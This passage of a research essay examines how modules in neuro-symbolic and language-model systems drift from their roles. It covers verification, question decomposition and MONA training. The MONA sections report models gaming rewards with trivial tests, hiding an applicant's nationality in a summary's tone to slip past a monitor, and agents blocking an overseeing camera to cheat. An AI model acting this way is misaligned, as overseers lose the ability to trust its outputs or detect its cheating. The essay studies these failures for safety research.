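Marconato and colleagues also note that reasoning shortcuts do not affect whether predictions obey the rules. Many predictors apply the rules each time they give an answer. One based on probabilistic logic computes

P(answer) ∝ Σ P(concepts),

where the sum covers only the concept vectors that are consistent with the answer under the rules. An answer that no concept vector allows gets a probability of zero, however bad the extractor is. (Semantic Loss offers no such guarantee, because it uses the rules only during training, and the trained network can break them on new inputs.)

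The protection this gives depends on what the constraint refers to. A speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour, enforced on the command sent to the motor, works with any extractor. But "stop for pedestrians" refers to a learned concept, so it works only if the extractor recognises pedestrians correctly. The ambulance in the table obeys that rule perfectly, but only according to its own reports.

Limiting outputs is the benefit that depends least on modules keeping their roles, but it only covers hazards that a designer can describe without learned concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several near-term uses that seem to fit, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only within a permitted area.

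### What a proof about pedestrians covers

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a given range. For a neuro-symbolic system, the property might be "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". The verifier needs a definition of "pedestrian", and in the approach Marconato and colleagues describe, that definition is a trained concept extractor, often from a third party. The proof then covers only the images that the extractor classifies as showing a pedestrian.

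With the extractor in the table, there are no such images, so no case could make the statement "whenever the extractor reports a pedestrian, the vehicle stops" false of the ambulance. The statement is therefore true, and a verifier would be right to certify it.

Such a proof can still be useful with a better extractor. If the vehicle provably stops whenever the extractor reports a pedestrian, it can only drive on towards a real one when the extractor has missed them. So

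P(pedestrian present and vehicle goes) ≤ P(pedestrian present but not reported).

People can estimate the right-hand side with labelled images, much as Subramanian and colleagues measured recall for `find`. The proof reduces a question about the whole vehicle to a question about one component's role. That second question still requires testing, and the estimate may not hold on roads that differ from those tested.

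Proofs about the rest of the system are becoming easier to produce. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even relatively simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work, which they hoped AI could automate. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software.

The fixed parts of a module program, such as a Python function that counts boxes, should be easy targets for this kind of work, but that still leaves the learned parts. A memory error can be defined exactly by what happens inside the computer, but no one has exactly defined which images show a pedestrian.

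#### Specifying the whole system instead

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend reducing the dependence on names by starting from a safety requirement for the whole system. Engineers may be unable to define correct object recognition, but they can define safety for a whole car, for example as not hitting anything. The verifier then splits this requirement into smaller ones for the components. Where a component has no specification, as is common for neural networks, automated tools can try to infer a contract that states what it must pass to the other components.

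For a car, such a contract might require the vision system to report every obstacle within braking distance, under any label. A system that labels pedestrians as red lights could satisfy it. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness to a named role, but it may be enough to prevent collisions. Someone still has to show that the network meets the contract on real roads, though, and many harms are harder to describe physically than a collision.

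Redundancy can reduce the risk of failure. If two components each fail at most once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail at most once in a million cases. But independence is a strong assumption for learned components. Two detectors trained on the same stop-and-go decisions could easily learn the same shortcut, in which case the second adds little protection.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

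Language models can follow Ought's plan literally, by breaking a question into smaller ones and answering those. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. It used an early model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

- In chain of thought, it writes out its reasoning step by step.
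- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers them, all in one continuous text.
- In factored decomposition, it writes sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question, and then combines the answers.

Researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer depended on it. They also added biasing cues, such as a user suggesting an answer, to see whether something the reasoning didn't mention had influenced the answer.

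| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with biasing cues, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Both kinds of decomposition were more sensitive to mistakes, so most of the extra sensitivity came from the question-and-answer format they share. The format did not reduce the effect of biasing cues, which hurt chain-of-thought decomposition more than plain chain of thought. Only separate contexts reduced that effect, much as hiding the other words helped the `find` module.

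Answering sub-questions in separate contexts (factored decomposition) lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with answering the same kind of sub-questions in one text. The model scored 79.7% with no written reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from reasoning.

Some influences can also bypass the separation. The step that writes the sub-questions receives the original question, so a bias can affect which sub-questions it writes. The step that combines the answers also receives the question and may ignore answers that don't fit. None of the measures in the table shows whether an individual sub-answer was correct.

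Two papers from 2026 add to these doubts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* found that, on questions that require two linked facts, models can answer both sub-questions correctly and still get the whole question wrong, or get the whole question right without answering its parts faithfully. As the title of *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* indicates, splitting a question doesn't supply facts that the model lacks, although it does help models to say "I don't know". A component can therefore stay in its role and still perform it badly, which is again the difference between drift and inability.

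#### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, argue that even with factored decomposition, each sub-answer may still depend on something the explanation never mentions. They illustrate this with earlier results in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman about 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, about 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

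The method first asks a language model for an answer and an explanation. A second model then lists the facts in the question and deletes those that the explanation doesn't cite as reasons for the answer. The first model gives the final answer by responding to the shortened question in a new context. For example, if the explanation doesn't cite gender, the shortened question omits the candidates' genders.

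The main test used factual questions with a hint attached, such as a user's stated preference for one option. For each fact in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it altered the model's answers and how often the explanations cited it as a reason. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore the user's opinion | With removal |
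|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

These improvements are large, but the researchers used only questions that suit the method, the 100 for Qwen and 86 for Gemma where the hint had changed the model's answer. The method also depends on the second model finding every relevant fact, and on the new explanation crediting the same facts as the old one. It doesn't address explanations that credit something the model never used.

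Removal also works by limiting what a step receives, but the limit comes from the model's own explanation, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts each step may see.

### The reward that each step receives

Besides restricting a step's information, designers can keep it in its role by changing what training rewards it for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA*, using systems where a model acts in several steps and each step gets its own reward. In their experiments, step-by-step rewards weren't enough to keep the steps in their roles.

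In the first experiment, a language model turned a written request into a program by first writing test cases and then writing code to pass them. The model earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for writing code that passed them. The first reward did not require the tests to cover the whole problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to maximise its own reward plus the rewards expected later:

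rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where rᵢ is the reward for step i and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The test-writing step therefore gains from making the next step easy. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. This is role drift, even though the drifting step had a reward of its own.

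Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each step on rᵢ alone, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The rewards were the same as before, but the tests no longer degenerated. The model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

#### A leak through the tone of a summary

The second experiment is even closer to a module program. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

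Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. In one hypothetical pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the rewrite for the Welsh applicant described income and expenses neutrally, while the one for the English applicant warned of an extremely low margin. The monitor almost never objected. But when the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the decisions got much worse, which shows that they depended on nationality. The same switch had no effect on the model trained with MONA.

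The second step never received the original application, so this design has the kind of restricted interface that helped module networks. But a paragraph of English can carry more hidden information than a count or a mask. A narrow interface is safer than a wide one, but it protects less if training rewards the sender for getting information through.

The monitor's penalty mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality. MONA prevented the hidden signal by giving the rewriting step no reward for better loan decisions.

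In a further test, the researchers gave each rewrite to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the quality of its decision, rather than the overseer's judgement, as the reward for the rewriting step. The hidden signal reappeared. A reward for a single step can still depend on the outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that several automatic methods for producing step-by-step feedback work this way.

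*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among the remedies, describes a failure in tool-using agents that resembles how Layer-count used `find`. If the reward depends only on the final state, an agent may call a search engine and then guess the answer from its prior knowledge.

### Supervising every step, and what it costs

An obvious way to prevent drift is to supervise every step. The text experiments support this, since noisy labels for two kinds of module made the others more faithful as well. But that system also kept learning from final answers, and in *MONA*, learning from final answers was enough to corrupt the test-writing step.

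The difference probably comes from how completely the supervision described each step's job. The labels for `find-num` specified exactly which numbers it should return. The reward for tests measured correctness but not coverage, and the model learned to exploit that gap. Supervising a step protects only the part of its role that the supervision describes. If that description is incomplete, it also matters whether rewards from later steps reach the supervised step.

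The first objection is the human effort needed to supervise individual steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for these steps require expertise and careful annotation, and that every added reward gives the system something new to exploit. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) similarly warns that models can learn to game a monitor of their reasoning. A comment on Ought's post suggests that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well.

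The cost objection looks weak for simple perceptual steps. The text system needed labels for only a small share of its questions, and Gupta and colleagues' paired-question method needed no labels for module outputs. The objection is stronger for steps that require judgement, where a designer may have to train another model to stand in for the overseer.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned overseer in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn extra reward by blocking the camera that monitors it and pushing in a second box. In the original researchers' data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it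 did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

This result is weak evidence about how safe learned overseers are. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the low score to too little training. An agent that rarely manages to do anything has had little chance to learn to cheat. Longer runs would show whether the agent learns to do the task, to cheat, or both.

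Process supervision also lowers performance, which gives developers a reason to abandon it even if they have the resources for it. Ought acknowledges that structured systems for vision and language performed worse than end-to-end ones and that nobody knew how to make them competitive. In the NLVR2 experiments the drop in performance was fairly small, but even the most faithful version was far from fully faithful.

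The harder objection is that people cannot judge some steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. Anyone can see whether `find[dogs]` has found the dogs, but judging whether a set of tests covers a problem takes an expert, and there may be no one who can judge a single move in a long research plan. Splitting such a step further helps only if the split is correct and the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, a 72-billion-parameter model broke down questions that had known decompositions, and 17 of the 120 breakdowns that the researchers checked were invalid.

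MONA is also likely to hold a system back most where the system understands more than its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder but which proved brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for far more capable ones, whose plans people might be unable to distinguish from harmful strategies that merely score well.
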